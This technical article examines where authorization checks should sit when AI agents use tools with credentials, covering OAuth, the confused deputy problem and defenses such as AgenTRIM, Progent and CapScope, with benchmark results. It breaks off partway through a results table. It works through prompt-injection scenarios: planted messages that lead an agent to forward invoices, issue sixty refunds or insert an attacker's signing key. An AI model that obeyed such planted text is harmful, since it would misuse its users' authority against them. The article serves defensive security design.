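# Where authorization checks belong when AI agents call tools with credentials

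## Tool calls, credentials and the principles of access control

An AI agent is a language model that acts through other software. The model only produces text, while ordinary programs search the mailbox, change the database record or send the payment, and they need permission to do so. Authorization is the decision whether to allow a requester to perform an action. In an authorization check, some component makes that decision before the action happens. Engineers disagree about which component should make it when the requester is an agent. Their arguments depend on how models call tools and on a few ideas about access control that are decades older than language models.

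### Tool calls

A program reaches a language model through a model API, a network interface that accepts text and returns the model's output. Alongside the text the program can send tool definitions. Each consists of a name, a description in plain language and a schema, meaning a formal list of the arguments that the tool takes. The model's output may then contain a tool call, which is a structured request with the name of a tool and values for its arguments. The usual textbook case is a weather lookup, which Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) writes like this:

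```json
{ "name": "get_weather", "arguments": { "location": "New York" } }
```

Some program looks up the weather and sends back a result, in slightly shortened form:

```json
{ "type": "text", "text": "Temperature: 72°F. Conditions: Partly cloudy" }
```

The harness is the program that manages this exchange. It adds the tool's result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model, which may respond with another tool call. This cycle, called the agent loop, repeats until the model responds without a tool call.

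According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, "The model never runs anything on its own." The model receives a tool's definition and result, but not the code that produces the result. That code runs outside the model, usually in the developer's program but on Anthropic's servers for a few tools, such as web search.

OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, lists weather lookups alongside refunds for lost orders, and calls for both have the same form. The lookup is harmless, but the refund has a lasting effect once a service (the system that performs the action, in this case a payment processor) commits it, or makes it final. In both companies' formats, a call consists of a name, arguments and an identifier that matches the result to the call. It has no field for the person who wants the refund or for a credential, a secret such as a key or token that the service accepts as proof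 of permission. The program that carries out the call has to supply these from somewhere else.

Without a common standard, developers would have to write separate code to connect each application to each service. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 to address this problem (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026). A service, or someone acting for it, runs an MCP server that offers tools, and any application that follows the protocol can request the list of tools and call them. The Model Context Protocol project (2026) reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main development kits, a count of software installations, not people. Under the MCP specification, credentials belong to each request, not to the connection. The revision of July 28, 2026 also made the core of the protocol stateless, so a server cannot rely on the connection to relate one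 tool call to the next. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, created between November 2024 and February 2026, with a growing share that act on the outside world.

### Authentication, authorization and credentials

A system can correctly authenticate who is making a request and still wrongly authorize what they ask to do. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines authenticating as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, and authorizing as granting access to a principal, the entity that holds permissions and is accountable for their use. In the paper's airline example, a reservation agent and a boarding agent can both prove who they are, but they have different permissions. The reservation agent may book and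 cancel seats for people whose names he can supply. The boarding agent may also print the list of everyone on his flights. The airline may want to keep that list from the reservation agent so that a police request for it goes to the right level of management.

The 1975 glossary uses "authorize" for something a person does in advance. Surapani and colleagues use the word for the decision made at the time of the request, and they point out that an agent may hold a valid token and still lack authority for the specific action it requests. With agents, the grant may precede the action by hours and hundreds of calls.

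A service has little basis for authorizing a request except the credential that arrives with it. The simplest kind is an API key, a long random string that the service issues to an account and that a program sends with each request. Keys commonly work until somebody revokes them, and many allow everything that the account can do. An API key is usually also a bearer credential. Jones and Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage*, define a bearer token as one that any party in possession of it can use. In an example from the Model Context Protocol specification, a shopping server creates a basket and returns an identifier that later calls use to add items. If the server does not authenticate its callers, the identifier is a bearer token, because anyone who learns it can fill the basket. A server that does authenticate them should treat the identifier as only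 a name and check on every call whether the caller may use that basket.

Services commonly limit the damage from a lost or misused token by giving it an expiry time, after which it stops working, and one or more scopes, which label the kinds of operation it permits. For example, a mail provider might offer one scope for reading messages and another for sending them.

OAuth is the standard way to give such a token to third-party software. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes it as a way for a third-party application to get limited access to a service on behalf of the person who owns the account. For example, a user wants a scheduling application to read her calendar. The application sends her browser to the calendar provider, where she logs in, so the application never handles her password. The provider shows her which scopes the application wants. If she approves,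 it issues the application a token to present with each later request. This delegated access lets the provider tell that a request comes from an application she has approved for those scopes. An application can also obtain a token on its own behalf, with no user involved, but it must then keep its users' access separate itself.

Her approval happens once, and it covers a class of operations. A token with a scope for sending mail will typically serve for any message to any address until it expires. MCP's own authorization rules build on OAuth, as Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) note in *Delegation Without Trust*. (Both work for VotalAI, a company that sells access control for agents.)

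### Least privilege and complete mediation

Saltzer and Schroeder list eight principles for the design of protection mechanisms, and the argument about agents leans on two of them.

Least privilege means that every program and user should operate with the smallest set of privileges that the job requires. This limits the damage from an accident or error and shortens the investigation afterwards, because fewer programs could have misused the privilege. Applying the principle requires someone to know what the job needs. Someone does know this for a payroll program, but an agent told to arrange a business trip picks its steps as it goes, and might need the calendar, the mailbox, an airline's site and a payment card. The agent stalls if the developer grants only what the trip is certain to need, but granting everything it might need abandons least privilege.

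Complete mediation means that the system must check every access to every object for authority. Saltzer and Schroeder call this the primary underpinning of the protection system. They say it requires a foolproof method of identifying the source of every request. They also say designers should be skeptical of proposals to save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the system would have to update that result if authority changed. They raise the difficult case of an owner who withdraws access while somebody is using the file. Letting the user finish may allow him to keep reading something sensitive, but cutting him off immediately may ruin his work.

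A service that validates an OAuth token on every request satisfies complete mediation in a sense, but each validation confirms only that someone once approved this kind of operation for this application, and that approval is itself a remembered result. Surapani and colleagues want a check at each tool invocation instead of implicit permission from a broad credential that the agent received at the start. Whether token validation is enough depends on whether one access means sending mail in general or sending a particular message to a particular person. When an agent reads a file, the file name and the operation cover most of what matters. For a payment or an email, nearly everything that matters is in the arguments, so a check that ignores them is of little use even if it runs on every request.

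A companion principle, fail-safe defaults, is that a system should refuse access unless it has been explicitly permitted. Saltzer and Schroeder's reason is that mistakes in rules that permit access tend to cause refusals, which people complain about, while mistakes in rules that forbid access tend to let something through, perhaps unnoticed.

### The confused deputy

A system can check every access and still allow one it should refuse. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells what he calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, which translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded which language features people used in a file in a system directory, SYSX, so the staff gave it a license to write files there. The same directory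 held the company's billing records. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for his debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had a license for that directory, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

The operating system checked the compiler's authority, but the customer's was the one that mattered. Hardy attributes the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority, its own license and whatever the customer lent it by running it, with no way to specify which one to use for a given write. The term "confused deputy" has come to mean a program that uses its own authority to serve a requester who lacks that authority.

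Hardy considers the obvious fixes. The compiler could block debugging output to SYSX, but some people might have good reason to want it there, and the directory's name did not yet exist when the programmers wrote that code. The compiler could reject the billing file by name, but then someone would have to change the compiler for every new sensitive file. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities. Some applications soon needed more than two, and some authorities covered things other than files. At Hardy's last count, the rule for opening a file contained fourteen logical operators.

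Hardy's remedy is the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an unforgeable ticket that names an object and proves that whoever presents it may have access. Instead of a file name, the customer gives the compiler a capability for the output file. A customer who has no right to write the billing records lacks a capability for them, and so cannot give the compiler one. Hardy had an interest in this remedy because his employer, Key Logic, built an operating system on it, but his account of the problem does not depend on capabilities being the solution.

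A bearer token resembles a capability in that possession is enough to use it. But Hardy's capability designates one particular file, while a typical token covers a whole class of operations, and the particulars arrive separately as arguments in a tool call. The same separation existed at Tymshare, where the file name came from one party and the authority from another. OpenAI advises developers in its guide not to make the model fill in arguments that the program already knows. A refund tool, for example, may take no order number from the model because ordinary code supplies it. OpenAI recommends this to reduce the model's work, but it also helps security because the model can't select the wrong order.

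### Prompt injection

Prompt injection occurs when a model reads text in its data and follows it as if it were an instruction from the user. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize the day's mail, and one message, from a stranger, contains an instruction to forward the last three invoices to an outside address. The harness returns the message as a tool result, so the user's request and the stranger's instruction are both text in the same conversation. The model may summarize the instruction, or it may emit a call to the forwarding tool. If it emits the call and nothing intervenes, the harness attaches the user's token, and the mail provider receives a valid request from an application with permission to send.

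The agent is now in the compiler's position, using the user's authority to act on text a stranger wrote. Surapani and colleagues therefore classify prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy and a way around authorization, and object to treating it purely as a weakness in machine learning. They observe that an inbox is both something the agent has permission to read and a source of hostile instructions. Dantuluri and Sundi describe the problem more briefly: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended."

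The agent is arguably in a worse position than the compiler. Tymshare's programmers knew which of the compiler's writes were for the customer and which were for the statistics, so they could tell it which authority to use for each. An agent's tool call, however, carries no reliable mark of the text that led to it. Capabilities also help less here, because the user does have the right to send mail and would gladly have given the agent a capability for it. Only a capability that also fixed the recipient would have stopped the agent from mailing the invoices.

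Dantuluri and Sundi conclude that designers should assume an attacker completely controls the model's output. This is a worst case, since a model may well ignore an injected instruction, but it seems the right assumption for an authorization check, which is needed when the model follows one. The same check can also catch mistakes that involve no attacker, such as a model confusing two customers with similar names and refunding the wrong one.

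Saltzer and Schroeder's demand for a foolproof way to identify the source of every request is hard to meet when agents call tools. Surapani and colleagues note that the actor that chooses an action, the user who requested the task, the program that holds the credential and the service that receives the request may all be distinct. The harness, the program that runs the agent, has the conversation, while the service controls the account and any money in it. The credential may be held by the harness or by a credential broker, a component outside the agent's reach that attaches credentials to outgoing requests. If every access should be checked, which of these components can check an agent's requests?

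## How one credential comes to serve a whole loop of calls

Which component can check a tool call depends on which program executes the call and where the credential is at that moment. Current model APIs allow four arrangements, which differ in how much information the developer's program receives before an action happens. In all four, the developer grants access before anyone knows how many calls will follow.

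OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (June 13, 2023) introduced the interface for two models. OpenAI warned at the time that untrusted data in a tool's output could lead the model to take unintended actions, and recommended that applications ask the user before sending an email or making a purchase.

### The loop

In Anthropic's version the loop depends on one field in the model's response, the stop reason. If its value is `tool_use`, the model has asked for one or more tools and the loop continues. Any other value ends it, for instance because the model has finished its answer, refused, or reached its limit on output. A minimal harness looks like this in pseudocode:

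```python
token = get_token()                      # one grant
messages = [user_request]
reply = ask_model(messages, tools)

while reply.stop_reason == "tool_use":
    results = []
    for call in reply.tool_calls:        # one or several
        results.append(run(call.name, call.arguments, token))
    messages += [reply, results]
    reply = ask_model(messages, tools)
```

The program gets the token once, before the loop starts, and uses it in every pass. Nothing in the loop reduces what the token permits, so it permits as much after the fortieth call as before the first. The number of passes depends on the model's output, and therefore on the text in the conversation, including tool results. OpenAI tells developers that an application can continue for as many calls as the task requires. OpenAI also has a setting that limits the model to one call per reply, but this does not limit the total,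 because the loop runs again.

An obvious place for an authorization check is the line that runs the tool. OpenAI's sample program has no check there. It takes an astrological sign from the model's call and passes it to a horoscope function. Omitting the check is reasonable for horoscopes, but a developer who swaps in a refund function has to add one. OpenAI's strict mode can't replace the check, because it only makes the model's arguments fit the tool's schema. It prevents a refund call with no amount, but not a refund for the wrong order, since that call also fits the schema.

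### What a call carries

Anthropic's tool calls have a field named `caller`, which might seem to identify the person behind the request. With an invented refund tool, a call would look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "tool_use",
  "id": "toolu_abc123",
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "input": { "order_id": "1182", "amount_usd": 40 },
  "caller": { "type": "direct" }
}
```

According to Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling*, "direct" means that the model emitted the call itself. The alternative value identifies the model-written code that made the call. The field of the same name in OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* has the same purpose. Both fields record how the call arrived but not who authorized it.

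A credential travels with a call to an MCP server but is outside the call itself. In an example for the July 2026 revision from Arcade, a vendor of software for agents, an agent books a cabin with a request that has the bearer token in one HTTP header and the tool's name in another. The body of an MCP request contains the tool's name again, the arguments, and some metadata about the client software. In the sample from Model Context Protocol, that metadata gives the client's name as "my-app" and its version as 1.0.

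A server can determine from all this which software sent the request and what the token permits, but not whether the user asked for this particular refund. Adding an argument for the model's reason would not solve this, because the model would write that argument too, and an injected instruction could control the reason as easily as the amount.

### When the application runs the tools

Anthropic says most tool calls go to tools that developers define and run themselves. The credential stays in the application, or somewhere the application can reach, and the model provider never needs it.

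Every tool call passes through the application before it runs, so a single check just before the line that runs the tool covers every call. That check can use the user's request, the whole conversation and the call's arguments.

How easily code can check a call's arguments depends on the tool. A refund call has an order number and an amount, which a few lines of code can compare with a rule. Anthropic publishes ready-made definitions for a few common tools that the application runs itself, including a browser and a shell, which executes typed commands. A shell call has a line of text that might list the files in a directory or send a request to the payment processor with a key from a configuration file. Checking the call then requires predicting what the command will do, and the command may be able to reach credentials that don't appear in any tool definition.

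### When the provider runs its own tools

Anthropic's own servers run web search, web page retrieval and code execution. When an application enables web search and sends one request, the model may search, read the results and search again several times before the application gets a response. The loop is the same as before, but it runs inside Anthropic's systems. The application supplies only its own key for the model API, not a credential for an outside service.

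Since the application takes no part in this loop, it has to set its conditions in advance. Anthropic's *Server tools* lists the main ones, which are a maximum number of uses and a list of either allowed or blocked web domains. If the model reaches the loop's iteration limit, the response comes back with the stop reason `pause_turn`, and the application decides whether to let the work continue. This pause depends on the number of iterations, regardless of what the model did in them, so it limits cost better than it prevents harmful actions.

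Control can also return to the application earlier, when the model calls one of Anthropic's tools and one of the application's tools in the same reply. Anthropic then waits for the application's result before running its own tool, and the application can read the pending call in the meantime. The application can't easily allow its own tool call and refuse Anthropic's, though, because a follow-up request that no longer defines the waiting tool fails with an error. To refuse the pending call, the application apparently has to abandon the turn.

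Provider-run tools mostly read data, but reading can still cause harm. OpenAI describes a web page that instructs the model to look up a customer in a company's records and put the customer's email address into a URL. Fetching that URL discloses the address, even if the records tool is read-only. OpenAI suggests splitting such work into two requests. The first gathers public facts with only web search enabled, and the second uses those facts with access to the records but not the web.

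### When the provider calls a remote server

OpenAI and Anthropic can also call a remote MCP server for the application. The application includes the server's address and a token in its request to the model API. The provider fetches the server's list of tools and gives it to the model. When the model picks a tool, the provider sends the call to the server and adds the result to the conversation. This may happen several times before the application receives a response.

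The token now leaves the application. OpenAI says it does not store the token or include it in the response, so the application has to send the token again with each request. An application that uses Anthropic's *MCP connector* must get its token through OAuth beforehand and refresh it as needed. For its hosted agents, Anthropic instead keeps credentials in a vault, which puts this approach in the same category as credential brokers.

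Model Context Protocol (2025) requires a token in every HTTP request, so the MCP server's log for a long task would show a valid token on every line. But the application may have supplied that token only once, without knowing about the individual calls.

By default, OpenAI pauses before each of these calls and asks the application for approval. Developers can turn this off, and an approval may not reflect what the user meant. OpenAI also recommends using MCP servers hosted by the company that runs the service, such as Stripe's own server for Stripe payments, rather than third-party servers. This advice matters more when the application sends a token, because a third party that receives a bearer token can use it.

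Without the pauses, the application controls the calls mainly by choosing which tools to enable. Both companies let developers list the permitted tools, and Anthropic also lets them block specific tools and enable the rest. Anthropic recommends disabling tools that write or delete data if the assistant should only read it, or if the developer wants a person to confirm changes.

A list of blocked tools is riskier than a list of permitted ones because it lets through any tool the server adds later. If a name in the configuration matches no tool on the server, Anthropic's API logs a warning internally but returns no error. So if a developer misspells the name of a dangerous tool in the blocked list, the tool stays enabled and the developer may never find out. A list of permitted tools follows the principle of fail-safe defaults, since the same mistake only makes a useful tool unavailable.

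A beta feature from September 2026 also lets an application pin a server's tool list, so the model keeps receiving the definitions the developer reviewed. The server still controls the code behind those definitions, and OpenAI warns that a server may change what a tool does without notice.

Limiting which tools a model can call does not limit what the token permits. OpenAI's built-in connectors, which it has deprecated for models released after September 1, 2026, are an example. The Gmail connector's mail tools only search and read, but they need a token with the scope `gmail.modify`. The equivalent Outlook tools need only `Mail.Read`. An application that connects Gmail this way hands over permission to change a mailbox just so that a model can read it. The model can't use the extra permission because it has no tool for changing mail, but somebody who steals the token could.

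MCP has some measures against overly broad tokens. A server may return a shorter list of tools to a caller whose token has fewer scopes, so a model with a read-only token might never receive the definition of a refund tool. Model Context Protocol (2026) also recommends that servers tell clients which scopes they need, so that clients don't request more. These measures work at the level of scopes, so they usually can't limit a token to a particular refund.

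A single credential can also serve many people. In a feature that Anthropic has made available to a limited set of organizations, an owner enters an API key or bearer token once, and Claude sends it with every call from anyone in that organization. The service can't tell from the credential which employee's agent is calling, so a check that depends on the employee's permissions would need to identify the employee some other way.

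### When the model writes a program

In the loops described so far, the model reads the results of the calls in one reply before requesting more. Programmatic tool calling removes that step. The model writes a script that makes many calls and branches on their results. Anthropic released its version in beta on November 24, 2025.

Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) describes a manager who asks which team members exceeded their travel budget. With ordinary calls, the model requests 20 people's expenses and reads more than 2,000 items. With programmatic calling, it writes one Python script that fetches the expenses, adds them up and prints the two or three people who went over. By Anthropic's count, a script with 20 or more calls saves 19 or more passes through the model. On complex research tasks, the average amount of text the model processed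 fell by 37 percent.

The provider runs the script in a closed environment. OpenAI's JavaScript environment has no direct network access, so a script can reach outside systems only through the tools that the application has enabled. When the script calls one of the application's own tools, it pauses while the application receives an ordinary tool call, runs it with its own credential and returns the result. The credential stays with the application, and the check in front of the tool still covers every call. OpenAI also lets a script call tools on remote MCP servers, and an approval request can pause the script, but Anthropic does not let a script call tools that come through its MCP connector.

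When a script makes the calls, the model loses its turn between them. In an ordinary loop, it might stop after a result shows that a customer has already received a refund. A script handles only the cases its author thought of. However, the results go to the script instead of the model, so an instruction planted in one can't influence the model unless the script prints it. Anthropic also mentions the danger of a result containing code that does harm if something in the environment executes it.

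One decision by the model now also stands behind an unknown number of actions. Consider an invented script:

```python
for order in await find_late_orders():
    await issue_refund({"order_id": order["id"], "amount_usd": 40})
```

A reader of these two lines can't tell whether they will produce one refund or six hundred, because that depends on what `find_late_orders` returns. Approving the script is therefore not the same as approving the refunds. This is probably part of why OpenAI advises developers to use direct calls for write actions by default, "to preserve a clear authorization boundary." With a direct call, the action and its arguments are complete before the application does anything.

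OpenAI tells developers to check the arguments and permissions of each call in their own application, even when the call comes from a hosted program, and to require approval for high-impact actions whether the model calls the tool directly or through a program. OpenAI and Anthropic both let a developer mark a tool for direct calls only. Anthropic describes its setting as guidance to the model, so an application that relies on the distinction is safer if it reads the `caller` field and refuses any refund that comes from a script.

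Scripts also make slow checks risky, because a delay can lead to a repeated call. If the application takes longer than about four minutes to return a result, Anthropic's script receives a timeout error, and the model typically retries the call. A refund that waits five minutes for a manager's approval could then go out twice. OpenAI recommends making tools idempotent where possible, so that repeating a call has no further effect. A payment processor can do this by recognizing a repeated request and returning the original result.

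### One grant, sixty refunds

In an invented example, a customer of an online shop writes that order 1182, which cost $40, never arrived. An employee tells the shop's agent to refund it. The payment processor issues the harness a token that lasts one hour and permits any refund from the shop's account.

Before it issues the refund, the agent reads the customer's earlier messages. One of them lists 59 other orders, placed by the customer's friends, and claims that shop policy is to refund $40 on each. The model treats this as an instruction and issues 60 refunds of $40. The agent has used one grant to refund $2,400, when the employee wanted to refund only $40.

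For every request, the payment processor could confirm that the token was genuine, had not expired and had the right scope. It could also confirm that the order existed, that the customer had paid at least $40 and that nobody had refunded the order before. If it checked each request separately, it had no reason to refuse any.

Some common precautions would not have helped much. At two seconds per call, the agent issues all 60 refunds in two minutes, so a five-minute token is as useful to the attacker as a one-hour token. A limit of $50 per refund would not stop refunds of $40. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification requires servers to limit the rate of calls, but a rate that suits a busy support desk might well allow 60 refunds, and limits on totals have other difficulties.

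A token that permitted only a refund of order 1182 would have stopped the other 59. But the payment processor would have to offer such tokens, and the harness would need the order number when it requested one.

What the shop's own program could have done depends on how the refund tool is called. If the application runs the tool, it receives each call before any money moves and can compare it with the employee's request about a single order. If the model provider calls the payment processor's MCP server with approvals switched off, the application may first learn of the 60 calls from a response that also contains their results. With approvals on, somebody has to answer 60 approval requests. If the model writes a script that calls the application's refund tool, the application receives 60 calls that all carry that script's identifier, so a check could consider them together.

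OpenAI's advice to have ordinary code fill in arguments it already knows would have changed the outcome. Suppose the employee has order 1182 open on her screen, and the harness fills in that order number. An injected instruction can still make the model call the tool 60 times, but every call is for order 1182. If the payment processor refuses to refund an order twice, only the first refund goes through.

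This protection needs two components because the harness has the intended order number and the payment processor has the record of past refunds. It doesn't cover an agent working through the day's complaints, because nobody knows the order numbers when that task begins.

### The information available at each checkpoint

The harness has the employee's request in her own words, the conversation and the call's arguments. Its information about the order comes from earlier tool results, which may be out of date or incomplete. When the model provider runs the loop, the provider's software does most of the harness's work. In that case, the application gets the same information, but often too late to stop a call.

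A credential broker receives the request on its way to the service, including the tool's name and arguments, but it receives the conversation only if the harness sends it. The 2026 revision of MCP makes the name and arguments easier to use. The tool's name now appears in an HTTP header, and a server can designate arguments for the client to copy into headers as well. According to Model Context Protocol, software between client and server can then act on them without parsing the whole request. Whole numbers can be copied but decimals cannot, so a refund tool would have to state its amount in cents for the client to copy it.

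A check on the headers would be useless if a client could put $40 there and $4,000 in the body. Arcade notes that servers have to reject requests whose headers and body don't match.

The service has first-hand information about the resource. A payment processor can check whether it has already refunded order 1182, and it receives the amount it is about to pay out, but it has no record of what the employee asked for. Under Model Context Protocol, servers should expect requests from several tasks. The processor can count the day's refunds from its own accounts, but the stateless protocol gives it no way to distinguish 60 refunds for one task from 60 refunds for 60 tasks.

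An MCP server can get some of the missing information by returning a request for further input, such as a form for the user, instead of a result. The client then repeats the call with the answers. A payment processor could use this to ask whether the user wants a refund. But the question and the answer both pass through the client, so the server has to trust the client to put the question to a person and report the answer faithfully.

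| Checkpoint | The user's task | The conversation | The call's arguments | Current state of the resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | Yes | Yes, including any planted text | Yes, but possibly only after the action if the provider runs the loop | Only as earlier tool results reported it |
| Broker | Only if the harness sends it | Only if the harness sends it | Yes, for requests that pass through it | Only if it asks the service |
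| Service | No, unless the client supplies it | No, unless the client supplies it | Yes | Yes |

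## The case for checking in the program that runs the loop

The harness has the user's request and receives every tool result, so it can record where each argument in a call came from. A payment processor that receives the order number 1182 can't determine whether an employee typed it or the model copied it from a customer's email. Surapani and colleagues describe the decision at a tool call as bringing together a record of who delegated which authority and a record of where the content behind the call came from, and a harness can keep both.

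A harness can also impose limits that a service doesn't offer. If a mail provider's only scope for sending covers every address, a developer can restrict an agent to one recipient with a few lines of code in the harness, without waiting for the provider to change anything.

A check in the harness, the program that runs the agent's loop, works even when the model follows a planted instruction. Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026) argue in *Authority Is Not a String* that the harness is the natural place to control an agent's effects because it carries out the calls. The check has to run before the call and be able to stop it, so a hook that only observes calls is not enough.

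Common software for building agents does less than this by default. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) examined LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's Agent Toolkit. All let developers choose which tools a model gets, but none has a default check that refuses a call because of its argument values.

### How AgentDojo tests a defense

Much of the evidence for checks in the harness comes from AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark by Debenedetti and colleagues. In it, an agent works with simulated bank accounts, Slack channels, travel bookings and office files. The benchmark has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 variants with a planted attack, according to *AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026). In one variant, a file the agent reads contains an instruction to send money to the attacker.

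The benchmark measures how many tasks the agent completes when it isn't under attack, how many it completes while under attack, and how many attacks succeed. All three numbers matter, because a harness that refused every call would stop every attack but also prevent the agent from completing any tasks.

Attack success rates depend heavily on the setup. Betser and colleagues tried five styles of attack on an unprotected GPT-4o agent, and the success rate ranged from 3.2 to 24.3 percent. The figures they collected from other papers for unprotected GPT-4o agents ranged from 17 to 51 percent. A defense that cuts the success rate to 2 percent in one paper is therefore not clearly better than one that cuts it to 4 percent in another.

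### Limiting which tools the model can use

The simplest check removes tools. In AgentDojo's tool filter, a model reads the user's request before the task starts and lists the tools the task needs, and the harness withholds the rest. If the user wants a summary of the day's mail, the agent gets no tool for sending mail, so it can't carry out a planted instruction to forward invoices.

Betser and colleagues compared this filter with their own system, AgenTRIM, and with a harness that simply repeats the user's request after each tool call. These are averages over five runs with the most successful style of attack:

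| Defense | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.1% | 60.4% | 24.3% |
| Repeated request | 78.5% | 70.5% | 11.9% |
| Tool filter | 62.8% | 56.9% | 4.6% |
| AgenTRIM | 77.1% | 69.2% | 2.3% |

The tool filter stopped most of the attacks, but the agent completed about 61 of the 97 tasks instead of 69. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) found a similar tradeoff in a smaller test. In a scenario where agents often chose more powerful tools than they needed, 40 percent of runs showed unsafe behavior. Shortening the list of permitted tools eliminated the unsafe behavior but reduced task success by 10 percent.

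AgenTRIM loses fewer tasks because it chooses the tools again at every step. By default, it treats read-only tools as low-risk and tools that change something as high-risk. When the model proposes only read-only calls, the harness keeps all the read-only tools. When the model proposes only high-risk calls, the harness exposes just those tools, and a second model judges each call. When the model proposes both kinds, the harness runs the read-only calls and defers the others.

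The judging model receives a short summary of the task's progress rather than the agent's reasoning, which makes it harder for the agent to lead it to a bad decision. But the summary draws on tool outputs, so planted text could still reach the judging model through it.

AgenTRIM completed more tasks than the unprotected agent, likely in part because the summaries discourage the agent from calling the same tool repeatedly, which Betser and colleagues often noticed in the test runs. The extra model calls made each task take about 1.8 times as long and cost about twice as much.

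Most of the attacks that still succeeded told the agent to visit a particular website, and this attack worked in about half of 21 attempts. AgenTRIM classed such visits as low-risk because they change nothing in the user's accounts. A visit can still disclose data through the URL, as in OpenAI's example of the customer's email address. An organization could reclassify the browsing tool as high-risk, but when Betser and colleagues classed every tool that way, the agent completed far fewer tasks.

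### Rules on arguments

A tool list can't distinguish a rent payment from a theft if both use the same transfer tool. The two calls differ in their arguments, so the next step is to write rules about those.

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, designed a small language for such rules. Each rule names a tool, says whether to allow or forbid calls to it, and lists conditions on the arguments. The conditions can compare numbers, match text patterns or require a value from a list. In this notation, a rule for the refund of order 1182 would be:

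```
allow issue_refund when { order_id = "1182", amount_usd = 40 }
```

For each call, Progent first applies any rules that forbid it, then any that allow it. It refuses the call if no rule matches, following the principle of fail-safe defaults. The decision doesn't use a language model, so the same call under the same rules always gets the same result. A refused call normally returns an error message that gives the reason and restates the user's task, so the agent can continue.

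In the refund example, this rule lets the first refund through and refuses the 59 for other orders. But suppose the planted message had told the model to refund order 1182 sixty times. Every call would match the rule, because its conditions cover only the current call's arguments, not earlier calls. If the payment processor didn't refuse duplicates, the shop would still lose $2,400.

A harness could record that the refund had already happened and withdraw permission. Progent can change its rules during a task, but only after a model judges that the latest call gives a reason to. Shi and colleagues list sending an email as a call that needs no update, so the rule might well stay in place after a refund. *AgentCap* (2026), a newer design, makes permission depend on the stage the work has reached. In a small scripted scenario, it blocked all three malicious calls. A version that limited only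 the permission's lifetime and the number of calls let eight through before the allowance ran out.

The rule for order 1182 is easy to write because the order number is in the request. In other tasks, the agent learns the details as it works. In Progent's main example, the user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list in an email from Alice. The first set of rules allows only a search for that email. One item on the list is to post a summary of recent emails to the user's Slack account, so a model proposes rules for reading mail and posting to Slack. When the agent learns that the account name is `alice`, the model proposes limiting Slack messages to that recipient. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to `eve@evil.com`. No rule allows sending email, so the harness refuses the call, and the agent then posts the summary.

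The model that proposes these changes reads untrusted text, so an attacker could try to use that text to make it propose rules that allow too much. Progent therefore applies new rules automatically only if the old rules already allowed every call that the new ones allow. Any other change needs approval. The rules are logical formulas, so a solver can check this condition exactly for every possible tool argument. In AgentDojo, only 6 percent of the changes needed approval.

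With GPT-4o, Progent reduced the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9 percent to 1.0 percent, and Shi and colleagues report that the agent completed its tasks at about the same rate as before. These runs approved every rule change automatically, so the approval step stopped no attacks. Rules written once from the user's request and never changed reduced the attack success rate to 2.5 percent, so most of the protection on this benchmark came from the initial rules. Such rules may be harder to write for longer and less predictable tasks.

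On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, the attack success rate fell from 70.3 percent to 3.9 percent. Most of the remaining failures involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

Progent's results have little independent confirmation. Betser and colleagues couldn't reproduce Progent from the documentation available to them, so their comparison uses figures from other papers. GPT-4o is also an old model, and newer ones resist planted instructions better. On Claude Sonnet 4, 6.8 percent of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent, and Progent reduced that to 0.5 percent. Companies don't always deploy the strongest model, though. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* describes a test of 27 models in which cheaper models attempted an unauthorized call in about 60 percent of cases, compared with 19 percent for flagship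 models.

### Separate rules for each agent

Many systems divide a task among several agents, and rules that fit the whole task may be too permissive for each agent. Bouras and colleagues give the example of a developer who asks for failing tests to be fixed. One agent, the runner, executes the tests, and another, the patcher, edits the source code. An attacker plants a message in the test output claiming that a signing key has changed and instructing any agent that reads it to write the new key into an ordinary source file. The attacker knows the new key and could use it to forge login tokens.

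The runner reads this message. If both agents work under the same rules, the runner can make the edit, because the task requires write access to the source code. Bouras and colleagues' system, CapScope, lets the runner read and run the tests, and gives write access only to the patcher.

CapScope sets permission limits for the whole task before any agent reads a file's contents. A model proposes the limits from the developer's request and the names of the project's files, and then ordinary code checks and freezes them. When one agent delegates work to another, the second agent can receive only permissions within those limits. The harness stores each agent's permissions outside the conversation, where the model can't edit them. It also splits compound commands, so permission to run `pytest`, a common test program, doesn't cover a second command joined to it.

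Bouras and colleagues tested this in May 2026 with the model qwen3.5-flash on five small repair tasks. They planted instructions in five places, such as source comments and test output, and ran each combination three times under each of four policies, for a total of 300 runs.

| Policy | Runs in which the attack took effect | Repairs completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
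| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
| Rules for the task, shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

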